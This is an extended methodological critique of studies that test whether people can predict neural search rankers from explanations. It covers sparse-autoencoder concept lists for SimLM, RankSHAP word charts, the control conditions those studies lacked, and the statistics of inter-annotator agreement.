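The recognition task is not evidence about ranking, because it involves no query and no comparison of scores. A student can recognize a passage from a few descriptions that fit it, largely disregarding how strong each concept is, but needs those strengths to predict an order. In the Jamaica example, swapping the two passages' tropical climate activations would leave every description in place, and a student could probably still match each list to its passage. But the sums would change to about 123 for the April passage and 56 for the October passage, reversing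 the predicted order.

The students in the ranking task also saw both passages, so without the lists they could have scored anywhere from about 50% to nearly as high as they did with them.

### Whether the explanations helped

Park and colleagues conclude that the explanations "help human annotators to simulate model predictions more accurately". "More accurately" implies a comparison with judgments made without the concept lists, but all 600 answers came from students who had them.

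The students were clearly not guessing, but the published results do not show how much the explanations helped them. Without the lists, students might have scored 60%, which would mean the explanations were responsible for most of their success, or 90%, which would mean the explanations made almost no difference. The pairs on which SimLM was wrong make the second possibility less likely but, for the reasons above, do not rule it out. A control condition testing students without the lists on the same pairs would have answered the question.

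For a second comparison, which would have needed no people, Park and colleagues could have applied a fixed rule to the 600 pairs, such as choosing the passage with the larger sum over shared concepts, and counted how often it agreed with SimLM. If it had agreed in 95% of cases, the lists would contain nearly everything a student needed, whereas at 75% the students must have got much of their accuracy elsewhere, most likely from the passages.

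There is some reason to think such a rule would fall short. With the $k=32$ autoencoder that produced the students' lists, the rebuilt vectors retrieve only about 67% of the relevant passages for the 2019 queries, compared with 77% for SimLM. Some relevant passages in SimLM's top 1,000 must therefore fall outside the top 1,000 when the vectors are rebuilt from concepts. For at least some pairs that straddle the cut-off, even someone who could calculate perfectly with all the concepts would probably disagree with SimLM. The recall figures do not show how many of the 200 such pairs with two relevant passages were affected.

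The participants were graduate students in machine learning, who are likely to know what an activation is and that similarity depends on what two vectors have in common. People who run or use a search engine might understand less from a list of numbered concepts. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that such explanations would work for the general public.

Park and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They note that the concepts found by sparse autoencoders are known to be incomplete and to depend on the training data, and they believe that theirs share these problems. They used a common type of autoencoder and left newer variants for later work. They say explanations of ranking models have no established baselines, so they relied mainly on language models as judges, whose answers vary with the wording of the prompt. They ran the human study to compensate, but it took so much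 labour that they could test only a sample of pairs. They do not list the lack of a condition without explanations among these limits.

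## Scoring well without understanding the concepts

The students could have scored above 90% without knowing what any of the concepts meant. They could have picked the passage that answered the query better, or compared the numbers in the lists without reading the words. Many of the pairs may also have had such a wide gap in score that almost any sensible method would have worked. These explanations can all be partly true, because a wide gap makes both relevance and the numbers more reliable guides.

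### Guessing by relevance

Students could have scored well on the 400 pairs with two relevant passages by always choosing the better answer. On the 200 pairs where SimLM preferred an irrelevant passage, this could have worked only if the relevance labels were very often wrong. Suppose the passage labeled irrelevant is actually the better answer in a share $m$ of these pairs, and the two passages are equally good in a share $t$. A student who goes by relevance would be right on all of the first group and half of the second, for an accuracy of $m+t/2$. Reaching 0.921 requires $m$ to be at least 0.84. Some of the labels must be wrong, but it is hard to believe that 84% are. Relevance cannot be the whole explanation unless the students knew that SimLM had erred on all these pairs.

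This shortcut could still account for most of their success on the other 400. Experiments with a language model as the student show how strong such shortcuts can be. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model had to predict the labels a text classifier would assign. When the prompt showed the class names, it did about as well without concept explanations as with them. When the experimenters replaced the names with anonymous labels, some explanations gave a significant advantage. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also found little separation when the names were visible, and examined whether the language models were mostly solving the classification task from prior knowledge. A ranker has no class names to hide, but the text of the query and passages reveals the answer, so the equivalent test would be to hide that text and show only the concept lists.

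Simple cues of relevance can partly predict a ranker's order, even without a human reader. In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) turned 20 principles of good retrieval into rules that compare two documents. For example, one rule prefers the document with more occurrences of the query's words, and another prefers the one where those words are closer together. They trained a simple model to predict a ranker's choices from the rules' preferences. The model was right on about 60% of pairs for two neural rankers on MS MARCO, and on 67% to 72% for three others on a collection of news articles and government documents. These figures are weak evidence of how well the students could have done, because a person who reads both texts can judge relevance much better than such rules.

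In *NEAT-IR*, Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the output of ColBERT, a neural ranker that keeps a separate vector for each word. They used 26 classical features, such as word-matching scores and the rarity of the query's words, on 48,250 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO. A model trained to order passages from these features almost reproduced ColBERT's ranking. Its NDCG@5, a measure that runs up to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list, was about 0.99. But a model trained to predict ColBERT's actual scores from the same features explained only about 28% of their variance.

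The two results are compatible because they depend on different features. The rarity of the query's words was the strongest predictor of the scores, but it is the same for every passage ranked for that query, so it cannot affect their order. The order depended mainly on how well each passage's words matched the query. Someone who knew only about word matching could therefore predict much of ColBERT's ranking without knowing how its network computes a score.

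An NDCG of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of pairs are in the right order, so it is less clear how much of the order simple cues reproduce. For example, if five passages are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a ranking that gets the first two right and reverses the other three still scores 0.991, although 3 of the 10 pairs are in the wrong order. *NEAT-IR* therefore shows that simple cues can reproduce a ranking well by a measure that gives little weight to many small errors, whereas a test of pairwise preferences counts every reversed pair as an error.

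Other rankers also depend less on word matching. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) found that language models used as rankers do not simply reproduce the order that word matching gives, and that their agreement with it varies considerably between models. SimLM does not simply reproduce that order either. Park and colleagues selected the 988 of 6,980 MS MARCO test queries for which the word-matching formula BM25 fails to place the labelled passage in its top 1,000. SimLM's mean reciprocal rank on these queries is 0.185, compared with zero for BM25. A student guessing by relevance would have needed to go by meaning on such queries, which graduate students can do.

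### Comparing the numbers

A student could score well on the pairs SimLM ranked wrongly by ignoring the words and comparing activations. The activations come from SimLM's own vectors, so they should roughly follow its scores whether or not it ranked the passages well. High accuracy on these pairs therefore doesn't show whether a student understood the concepts or only compared activations.

In the Jamaica weather example, the activation products for the printed shared concepts added up to 48.3 for the April passage and about 130 for the October one. The example does not give SimLM's answer. Its concept lists are truncated, but the missing entries are unlikely to change which total is higher. If the lists omit only the weakest entries, no missing activation is above 1.32 in the query or 1.20 in the April passage. Even if every other concept printed for the query were active in the April passage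 at 1.20, and every other concept printed for the April passage were active in the query at 1.32, the April total would be only about 120. To exceed the October total, it would need at least seven more shared concepts that appear in neither of those printed lists.

A student could get the same answer in a few seconds, without multiplying, by looking only at the concept with the highest number in the query. That number is 13.24, and the concept provides 94% of the October passage's total. The two passages have 3.65 and 9.29 for this concept, and the student would pick the one with 9.29. This would work equally well if the concept's description said "tropical climate", "property foreclosure" or nothing at all.

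*Explanations that Transfer* has an example in which the ranks are known. The query asks how kidney stones affect quality of life, and the figure gives activations for four concepts:

| Concept | Query | Passage ranked 1st | Passage ranked 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 |

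The products add up to 0.59 for the first passage and 0.42 for the other, which is the right order. The description "pandemic impact" makes no sense for this query, so a student who went by the words would probably disregard it, but multiplying correctly counts it in favour of the passage ranked first. This example favours arithmetic because this retriever, unlike SimLM, ranks by these activations directly, and the figure shows the four concepts that most separate the two passages' scores.

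Search results on the TREC queries show that the numbers are very informative even without descriptions. Plain products over shared concepts reach 74% of SimLM's NDCG@10 on the 2019 queries and 71% on the 2020 ones. For two other retrievers, Clavié and colleagues applied BM25 to unlabelled concepts and got better search results than with the retrievers' own cosines. Because Park and colleagues trained their SAE on the passages that the students later judged, the numbers may have been more accurate in the experiment than they would be for new text.

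Other evidence suggests that arithmetic is not a full explanation. Adding up the products gives the wrong answer for the query about pathogens. The quick check also fails there because the query's strongest concept has an activation of 3.66 in the virus passage and only 2.84 in the immune passage that SimLM preferred. The published account also doesn't show whether any of the students multiplied or compared activations.

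Someone who compares activations knows that the ranker scores a passage higher when the passage strongly activates the same concepts as the query. But they can't apply this to a text without being given its activations. For example, they couldn't say which sentence to delete from the October passage to make SimLM prefer the April one. They would need to know what in the text activates the tropical climate concept, which they could learn only from the concept's description.

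### Wide and narrow gaps

People's average accuracy depends on which pairs they are tested on. Suppose they correctly predict the ranker's preference on 97% of pairs whose scores are far apart and 60% of pairs whose scores are close. They will average 91% on a set where 85% of the pairs have scores far apart, but about 79% on a set with equal numbers of each kind, even though they understand the ranker equally well in both cases.

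The students' pairs probably tended to have large score gaps. In 400 of the 600 pairs, one passage ranked in SimLM's top 1,000 out of 8.8 million and the other did not. Such passages will usually differ a lot in score. Even within the top 1,000, two passages drawn at random are within 50 ranks of each other only about 10% of the time.

Studies that sort pairs by the gap between the two items find that predictions are more accurate when the gap is larger. Völske and colleagues divided their pairs into 24 groups by the difference in the ranker's scores. Their rules predicted the order poorly when the difference was small and much better when it was large. In *SABER-Math* (2026), which tests search in mathematics, a language model chose the better of two candidates. It agreed with human annotators on 78.0% of all pairs and on 86.3% of those at least 50 places apart in the final ranking. *Scientific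 Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 order items by properties such as solubility. The model was near chance on items with similar values and right about 65% of the time on those furthest apart.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) explains what one can learn from errors at different gaps, using the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the better of two items wins a comparison with probability

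$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in their underlying quality. At $\Delta=0.1$ the odds are about 1.1 to 1, so a judge who picks the weaker item has told us almost nothing. At $\Delta=4$ they are about 55 to 1, and the same choice is strong evidence that something is wrong with the judge.

The argument needs some adjustment for people predicting SimLM, because SimLM always puts a given pair in the same order, however close the scores. An error on a wide gap still shows that a person has misunderstood something basic. But correct answers on narrow gaps become good evidence of understanding, since a person can get them consistently only by knowing in some detail what affects the score. A group that was right on 90% of the narrowest pairs would have shown far more understanding than one that was right on 90% of randomly chosen pairs.

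Experimenters should plot accuracy against the difference in cosine, with separate curves for people with and without the explanation. The distance between the curves shows where the explanation helps. If the curves meet where the difference in cosine is large, the explanation added nothing for those pairs, however high the accuracy. Difference in rank is a poorer scale, because a hundred places may cover a large difference in score near the top and a tiny one further down. Park and colleagues had SimLM's scores for every pair, so they could have drawn the curve for people with the explanation without any new data.

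### What the rebuilt vectors would achieve

A rough calculation shows how well someone could do by reading the concepts purely mechanically, with every cross term and bias term included. Park and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.928 between SimLM's ranking and the one from the rebuilt vectors. To turn this into a share of pairs, one needs Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give formulas for both measures when the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution and the list is long:

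$$\rho_S=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2},\qquad \tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the original and the rebuilt scores. Solving the first formula for $r$ and putting the result into the second gives

$$r=2\sin\frac{\pi\times0.928}{6}\approx0.934,\qquad \tau\approx0.77,\qquad \frac{1+\tau}{2}\approx0.88$$

The rebuilt vectors would thus put about 88% of random pairs in SimLM's order, if the scores are normally distributed. Xu and colleagues also give limits that hold for any distribution, which allow a tau between 0.62 and 0.95, or 81% to 98% of pairs. With the SAE that keeps 128 concepts per text, the correlation of 0.959 converts to about 91%. The correlation of 0.806 on NFCorpus, a small medical collection, converts to about 81%.

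The students' 90% to 94% is close to the estimate of 88%, but the two figures are for different pairs. A random pair from the full ranking usually consists of two passages that have nothing to do with the query. Under the same normal assumption, one can estimate the accuracy for a given gap. If SimLM's scores for two passages differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the rebuilt vectors order them correctly with probability

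$$P(\Delta)=\Phi\left(\frac{r\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)\approx\Phi(1.85\,\Delta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Assigning each rank the score it would have among 8.8 million normally distributed scores gives these estimates:

| SimLM's ranks for the two passages | Gap in standard deviations | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 600 | 0.04 | 53% |
| 100 and 900 | 0.52 | 83% |
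| 100 and 5,000 | 0.98 | 97% |
| 100 and 100,000 | 1.96 | over 99.9% |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the few passages relevant to a query may score far above the rest instead of following a normal curve. But they show that the choice of pairs could move accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, even with the same concept lists read in the same way.

Arithmetic alone could easily produce 94% accuracy on pairs where one passage is far outside the top 1,000. When both passages are inside the top 1,000, its estimated accuracy is 83% even for ranks as far apart as 100 and 900, but the students, who had only the lists to calculate with, reached 90%. Either the highest scores are more spread out than a normal curve implies, which is plausible, or the students got some of their answers from reading the passages.

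### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Each method of answering depends on different information, so changing what people see would help show which method they use. The table gives the expected accuracy, relative to the original task, for a group using only one method.

| What people see | Going by relevance | Comparing numbers | Understanding the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages without lists | Same | Lower | Lower |
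| Concept numbers and activations, without words or passages | About 50% | Same | Lower |
| Passages and descriptions, without activations | Same | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| The full task with shuffled descriptions | Same | Same | Lower |

Real people would switch methods when they lost the information they had been using, so the results would be less clear-cut. The shuffled-description condition is still especially useful, because only people who relied on the meaning of the words should do worse in it.

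To test whether students use the meaning of the descriptions, the experimenter has to shuffle the descriptions once and keep the new assignment throughout. If concept 16018 is now called "property foreclosure", it must have that name in the query and in both passages. The concept numbers and activations stay the same, so the sum of the products does not change, and a student who compares numbers will give the same answers as before. Drawing new descriptions for each text would make a shared concept look like two different ones, which could confuse even students who ignore the meaning.

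*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) used a fixed shuffle of this kind on SAEs for three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. It reassigned each activation to a different concept but kept the values and the number of active concepts the same. Reconstruction became much worse, which shows that it depends on which concept each activation belongs to. The test involved no human readers or descriptions. Shuffling only the descriptions would test whether it matters which description goes with which concept.

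If accuracy drops when the descriptions are shuffled, the false descriptions may have confused people. A student who sees a passage about hurricanes described as "llamas" and "foreclosure" may stop trusting the lists, including the activations. The experimenter should therefore also test lists with no descriptions. If people do equally badly with shuffled descriptions and with none, the true descriptions were helping. If only the shuffled descriptions lower accuracy, the cause is more likely to be confusion. Some experiments on whole rankings use random attributions as a similar control.

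Völske and colleagues trained their model to predict randomly shuffled rankings instead of scrambling the explanation. Its accuracy stayed below 52%, so the method did not find a pattern where there was none. This is a useful check on a trained model, but it cannot show whether people use the words in an explanation.

Another option is to remove the explanation before the test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the language models see explanations only while they learn about the classifier, then predict its output for new texts without them. Park and colleagues' students always had activations for the passages they were comparing, so they could answer by arithmetic. If they had studied the lists for some pairs and then judged new pairs from the text alone, they would have had no numbers to compare, and any gain over students who had never seen a list would have come from what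 they had learned about SimLM.

Each of these conditions should include enough close pairs to analyse separately, since every group may score above 90% on easy pairs. Each condition also needs more answers than the original study collected. With accuracies around 90%, a difference between two conditions of up to about 6 percentage points could be chance with 200 pairs per condition, and up to about 3.4 points with 600. Using the same pairs in every condition would make the comparison more precise, but a different person would have to judge each pair in each condition, because people may remember passages they have already seen.

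## Experiments on reconstructing a whole ranking

Park and colleagues had no control condition, but an earlier study of a different kind of explanation did. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) asked 30 people to order passages using bar charts, some of which were random.

### Five passages and a bar chart

Each participant was given ten sets of five short passages from MS MARCO. A BERT-based ranker had already ordered each set for a query hidden from the participants. A chart showed important words, with green bars for words that had raised the passages containing them and red bars for words that had lowered them. Participants had to order the passages and guess the query.

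In the published example, the hidden query asks whether honey is a healthier substitute for sugar. One passage compares raw honey with white sugar. The others are about agave nectar, clover honey, calories, and why honey crystallizes. All five mention honey and four mention sugar, so a long bar for either word would do little to distinguish them. The word "healthier" appears only in the raw honey passage.

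Someone reading a chart like this can look for the listed words in the passages. With a concept list, the reader needs an activation for each text, because a concept may be active without any particular word being there. One chart also covers all five passages, while concept lists describe each text separately and leave the comparison to the reader. Unlike concept lists, the charts don't draw on the ranker's internal vectors. The methods that produce them remove words, run the ranker again and record how the order changes.

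The RankSHAP method does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among the members of a team. The members here are the $m$ different words in the set $M$, and the result is the NDCG of the order that the ranker produces when it sees only some of them. The importance of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[\text{NDCG}(S\cup\{i\})-\text{NDCG}(S)\right]$$

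The bracket is the improvement from adding the word to a set $S$ of other words, and the fraction turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which one could add the words. Suppose there are only two words, and NDCG is 0.6 with neither, 0.7 with "honey", 0.8 with "sugar" and 1.0 with both. Adding "honey" raises NDCG by 0.1 if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added second, so its importance is 0.15. The importance of "sugar" is 0.25, and the two add up to the full improvement of 0.4. Real passages have too many words to try every set, so Chowdhury and colleagues sampled 5,000 sets and kept the seven most important words.

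They compared this with three other methods. EXS explains each passage separately and adds up the results, and RankLIME fits a simple model to the whole list. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) also uses Shapley values, but it can measure each change by Kendall's tau between the original and new orders.

### From tau to pairs

Chowdhury and colleagues scored each participant's ordering of five passages by its Kendall's tau with BERT's ordering. Tau is the share of the ten passage pairs that the two orderings rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. These shares add up to 1, so the participant's pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$. Because this formula is linear, it also converts an average tau exactly into an average accuracy.

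| Chart | Participants' tau | Pairs in BERT's order | Tau by calculation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 61.5% | 0.12 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 71.5% | 0.36 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 73.5% | 0.41 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 76.0% | 0.43 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 78.0% | 0.59 |

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the last column without participants. They scored each passage by adding up the importance of the listed words it contained, then sorted the passages by these totals. Park and colleagues could have applied the same kind of fixed rule to their 600 pairs. The participants did better than the calculation with the four weaker kinds of chart and slightly worse with RankSHAP, which suggests that they relied on their own judgment where the chart was poor. The comparison is loose, however, because the calculation used BERT's ten highest-ranked passages for each of 200 queries, while the participants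 worked with sets of five.

Thirty people each ordered ten sets, which gives 300 orderings, or roughly 60 to 75 per condition. Random orderings of five passages have an average tau of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. With that much variation, a difference of up to about 0.14 between two conditions could be chance. RankSHAP's lead over the random charts is far larger than that, but its leads over RankLIME and RankingSHAP are not. An earlier version of the paper has no RankingSHAP condition and the same scores for the other four, so the RankingSHAP score may come from a later round of testing.

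### How people did with meaningless charts

The random charts contained no real information about how BERT had ordered the passages, yet people who saw them got about 62% of pairs right. An average that high would be very unlikely if they had been guessing. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that participants drew on their existing beliefs about the topics.

Another of their sets shows how easy this can be. Three passages are about cheetahs' speed and acceleration, one is about a test of nerve and muscle function, and one is about the squares on heart-monitor paper. A participant could assume that the query was about cheetahs and put the two medical passages last. If that assumption was correct, six of the ten pairs would be right. Guessing the other four would get two more right on average, for a tau of 0.6, which is higher than the average with RankSHAP charts. Most sets must have been harder,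 or the random condition would have scored better.

People scored 78% with the RankSHAP charts, 16.5 percentage points higher than with random charts. Without the random condition, readers would probably have compared the 78% with the 50% expected from guessing and credited the charts with a gain of 28 points. Even 16.5 points may overstate the benefit, because false charts can mislead people and nobody ordered passages without a chart.

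People can also learn to predict a ranking without an explanation. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm ranked posts by a single familiar concept that people and the algorithm rated alike, such as recency, number of likes or severe toxicity. For the other algorithms, such as one that ranked posts by their use of commas, they were right 54% of the time on average.

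People also know what relevance to a query means, so they may be able to predict a good search ranker fairly well if they can see the query. When the query is hidden, they first have to work out what the passages should be relevant to, which may be why the random charts led to only 62%.

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. About 8% scored at least 80% even though their description had little or nothing in common with the actual rule. For example, many people whose feed was sorted only by likes believed that retweets, replies or views also mattered. Posts with many likes tend to have many of these too, so the mistaken belief still produced correct predictions.

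The 16.5 points have a similar weakness, because the charts may have helped mainly by revealing the query. Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how close each guessed query was to the real one. The average was 0.69 with RankSHAP charts and 0.30 with random ones. Someone who has worked out that the query is about honey and sugar can order the passages by relevance without learning anything else about BERT. A chart that showed the query's words with bars of equal length might have worked almost as well. The experimenters could have tested this by showing everyone the query and checking whether RankSHAP charts still helped more than random ones.

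### Why 78% and 92% are not comparable

The two studies differ in at least four ways that affect accuracy, so these results don't show that concept lists explain rankers better than word charts do, even though concept lists had accuracies above 90% for a dense retriever.

The most obvious difference is that Park and colleagues' students could read the query and judge both passages against it, while Chowdhury and colleagues' participants had to infer it. A wrong inference could make the whole ranking wrong.

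The instructions also differed. The students had to choose the passage that SimLM ranked higher. The paper on RankSHAP describes its task as ordering passages from most to least important, but participants were asked to order them from "most relevant to least relevant based on the explanation". Participants who took this literally would have used their own view of relevance where the chart didn't settle the order, and lost points wherever BERT's ranking differed. The instructions also told them to read the passages only briefly and recommended at most three minutes per set.

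The students' pairs also probably tended to have wide gaps in score, whereas an ordering of five passages includes all ten pairs, four of which are neighbours in the ranker's order. A participant who was right on 95% of the six wider pairs and 55% of the four neighbouring ones would average 79%, about the same as with RankSHAP charts, but would do very well on a test made up of wide gaps. Chowdhury and colleagues do not say how they chose the five passages or how far apart BERT's scores were, so nobody can adjust for this difference.

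Finally, the explanations contain different amounts of information. Seven words with one bar each have to account for the order of all the passages. Their calculated tau of 0.59 means they reproduce the order of about 80% of the pairs among BERT's top ten. A student with concept lists, by contrast, had separate activations for the query and both passages, often for more than a dozen concepts.

Such studies can be compared by the gain over a control condition with the same passages and instructions. RankSHAP charts gave a gain of 16.5 points over random charts. Nobody has measured this gain for concept lists.

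### Finding, trusting and rating search results

Other user studies of explained search measure different outcomes, and some report larger gains. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used 36 Wikipedia articles, with each title as the query and the article's sections as the search results. Workers read a description of what a user wanted to know and picked the one relevant section out of five. They were right 66% of the time when they saw only a snippet of each section, and 91% of the time when each snippet came with a short explanation of what the section covered. With the explanations, they also agreed with one another more often and took less time.

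The improvement is large, but there was no ranker to predict. The experimenters put the results in random order, and the correct answer was the section that matched the description. The study shows that a few well-chosen words help people find what they are looking for. This help could even make people worse at predicting a ranker's mistakes, if they assume that the ranker also prefers the relevant passage. The user study by Leonhardt and colleagues has the same limitation, because it timed people as they judged whether a document was relevant to a query.

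*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) looks more like a test of pairwise preferences, because people compared two AI-generated answers to a question. The experimenters had deliberately made one worse, for example by generating it without source documents. Participants said which answer they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. But the explanations almost revealed which answer to choose, since some explicitly described the weaker one as having no traceable origin. The experimenters also decided which answer was better, so the result doesn't show whether people could predict a model's scores.

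In *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, Ramos and Eickhoff (2020) explained a real ranker, BM25, with a bar next to each search result showing how much each query word added to the result's score. Fifty people used this version, another 50 saw titles with abstracts, and a third group of 50 saw only titles. The group with bars rated it clearer why one result ranked above another. Their sessions lasted 67.6 seconds on average, against 70.7 with titles and abstracts and 85.9 with titles alone. They did no better than the other groups on a quiz about what they had found.

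Participants in that study did not have to predict an order. Seeing the bars would have made the task trivial, because the total length of a bar is the result's score and the result with the longer bar ranks higher. A person could get every pair right without knowing what BM25 does, much as a student with concept lists could compare activations without reading the descriptions.

Ratings of how well people understand a ranking come closest to measuring whether they can predict it. In *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing*, Chen and Eickhoff (2024) developed a questionnaire that scores a search engine's explainability from 0 to 1. A search engine scored 0.67 with bars like those of Ramos and Eickhoff and 0.44 without them. One item asks people whether they understand the order of the results and could recreate it, but the study did not test whether they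 could. Hase and Bansal's students could not tell which explanations helped them predict a model, so a higher rating on this item is not evidence that people could recreate the order.

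## Measuring agreement among annotators

Chowdhury and colleagues compared each participant's ordering with BERT's and with the other participants' orderings. Both comparisons are called agreement. Agreement between an annotator and the ranker is simulation accuracy, or how often the person correctly predicts the ranker's choice. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two people give the same answer, right or wrong. Two students who always pick the more relevant passage will agree on nearly every pair, including pairs where both are wrong because SimLM preferred the irrelevant passage.

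Most annotation projects have no answer key. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that researchers therefore check whether people working independently give consistent labels, because labels that change from person to person cannot all be correct. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two witnesses to an event may share the same prejudice. In a prediction experiment, the ranker's scores are the answer key, so researchers can measure accuracy directly and use inter-annotator agreement to find out whether people make the same mistakes.

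### Correcting for chance

Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. The usual coefficients subtract this expected agreement $A_e$ from the observed agreement $A_o$ and divide by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate $A_e$.

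Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators who label the same items. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator gives each answer, so $A_e=\sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$, where $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second annotators gave answer $k$. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, so $A_e=0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.6=0.54$ and kappa is 0.35.

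Fleiss' kappa is for three or more annotators, and different people may judge different items as long as every item gets the same number of answers. With $N$ items, $c$ answers per item, $n_{jk}$ people giving item $j$ the answer $k$, and $n_k$ such answers in total,

$$A_o=\frac{1}{Nc(c-1)}\sum_j\sum_k n_{jk}(n_{jk}-1),\qquad A_e=\sum_k\left(\frac{n_k}{Nc}\right)^2$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the items. If two of three annotators choose the first passage, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that item counts as 1/3.

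Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and lets some disagreements count for more than others:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad D_o=\frac{\sum_j\sum_{k,l}n_{jk}n_{jl}d_{kl}}{Nc(c-1)},\qquad D_e=\frac{\sum_{k,l}n_kn_ld_{kl}}{Nc(Nc-1)}$$

The distance $d_{kl}$ is 0 for identical answers. When annotators choose between two passages, the distance is 1 for different answers, and alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. On the 100 utterances, both come to 0.34. If annotators rated their preference from 1 to 5, a squared distance would make the gap between 1 and 5 count sixteen times as much as the gap between 1 and 2. A more general form of alpha also allows missing answers, so it is the natural choice when annotators judge overlapping but different sets of pairs.

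Expected agreement can be very high when one answer dominates. If 95% of utterances are statements, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time. Pairwise preferences avoid this problem if the experimenter randomly decides which passage to show first. Each position is then correct about half the time, so $A_e$ is close to 0.5 and kappa is about $2A_o-1$. If we treat the ranker as the second annotator, an accuracy of 0.903 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.81.

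For whole lists, Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two annotators, and it is also 0 on average for random orderings. With more than two annotators, one can average tau over all pairs of annotators.

### What an accuracy of 90% says about agreement

Suppose two annotators are each right on 90.3% of pairs and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

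$$0.903^2+0.097^2\approx0.825$$

This gives a kappa of 0.65. Because accuracy is fixed, higher agreement requires two people to be wrong on the same pairs more often than they would be if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 90% of pairs, both would be wrong on 4.7% of all pairs, compared with 0.9% for independent errors. Their agreement cannot fall below 80.6%, because one of them is right whenever they disagree.

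Annotators can make the same mistakes because some pairs are so hard that everyone guesses, or because something in the pair misleads everyone. The table compares these two cases for annotators who are each right 90.3% of the time.

| How people go wrong | Agreement of two people | Kappa | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every pair | 82.5% | 0.65 | 97.4% |
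| Everyone knows 80.6% of pairs and guesses the rest | 90.3% | 0.81 | 90.3% |
| The same 9.7% of pairs mislead everyone | 100% | 1.00 | 90.3% |

A majority vote corrects occasional independent mistakes but does not help when all the annotators are guessing or misled. Majority accuracy can therefore make an explanation look much more useful than it is to a single reader. Three people who are each right only 81% of the time would reach 90% by majority if their errors were independent. Studies should report individual accuracy because it measures how well someone predicts when reading an explanation alone, and a study that gives majority accuracy should say so.

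Collecting several answers per pair makes it possible to tell hard pairs from misleading ones. Six people who are guessing will all be wrong on only about one pair in 64, so if all six are wrong on many pairs, the explanation or the passages are probably misleading them. The query about pathogens may well be an example of this.

Kappa also depends on how the experimenter records the answers. If the categories are "first passage" and "second passage", annotators who are each 90.3% accurate and make independent errors have a kappa of 0.65. If the categories are "right" and "wrong", the agreement expected by chance is 82.5%, and the same answers give a kappa of 0. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the second isolates the annotators' tendency to make the same mistakes.

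According to Artstein, researchers in computational linguistics usually accept labels as reliable when the coefficient is above 0.8, and sometimes when it is somewhat lower. This convention suits prediction experiments poorly. If their errors were independent, people would need to be right on 94.7% of pairs to reach 0.8, so students who predicted SimLM correctly 90% of the time would fall short. The coefficient would also exceed 0.8 if the students all followed the same wrong rule.

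### One judge or several

Park and colleagues do not report inter-annotator agreement. If each pair went to only one student, as seems likely, the data contain no repeated answers from which to calculate it.

It is not entirely clear how the accuracies were calculated, because none corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 200. They are probably not majority-vote accuracies, since a majority vote on each pair would also give whole numbers. Two or three answers per pair would allow finer steps but could not produce 0.921. Six answers per pair could, but 1,200 answers can produce any three-decimal figure, so this is not evidence that all six students judged every pair. Perhaps Park and colleagues gave the students unequal numbers of each kind of pair and then averaged their separate percentages, or dropped some answers. The 0.943 in the companion task does fit 600 single answers.

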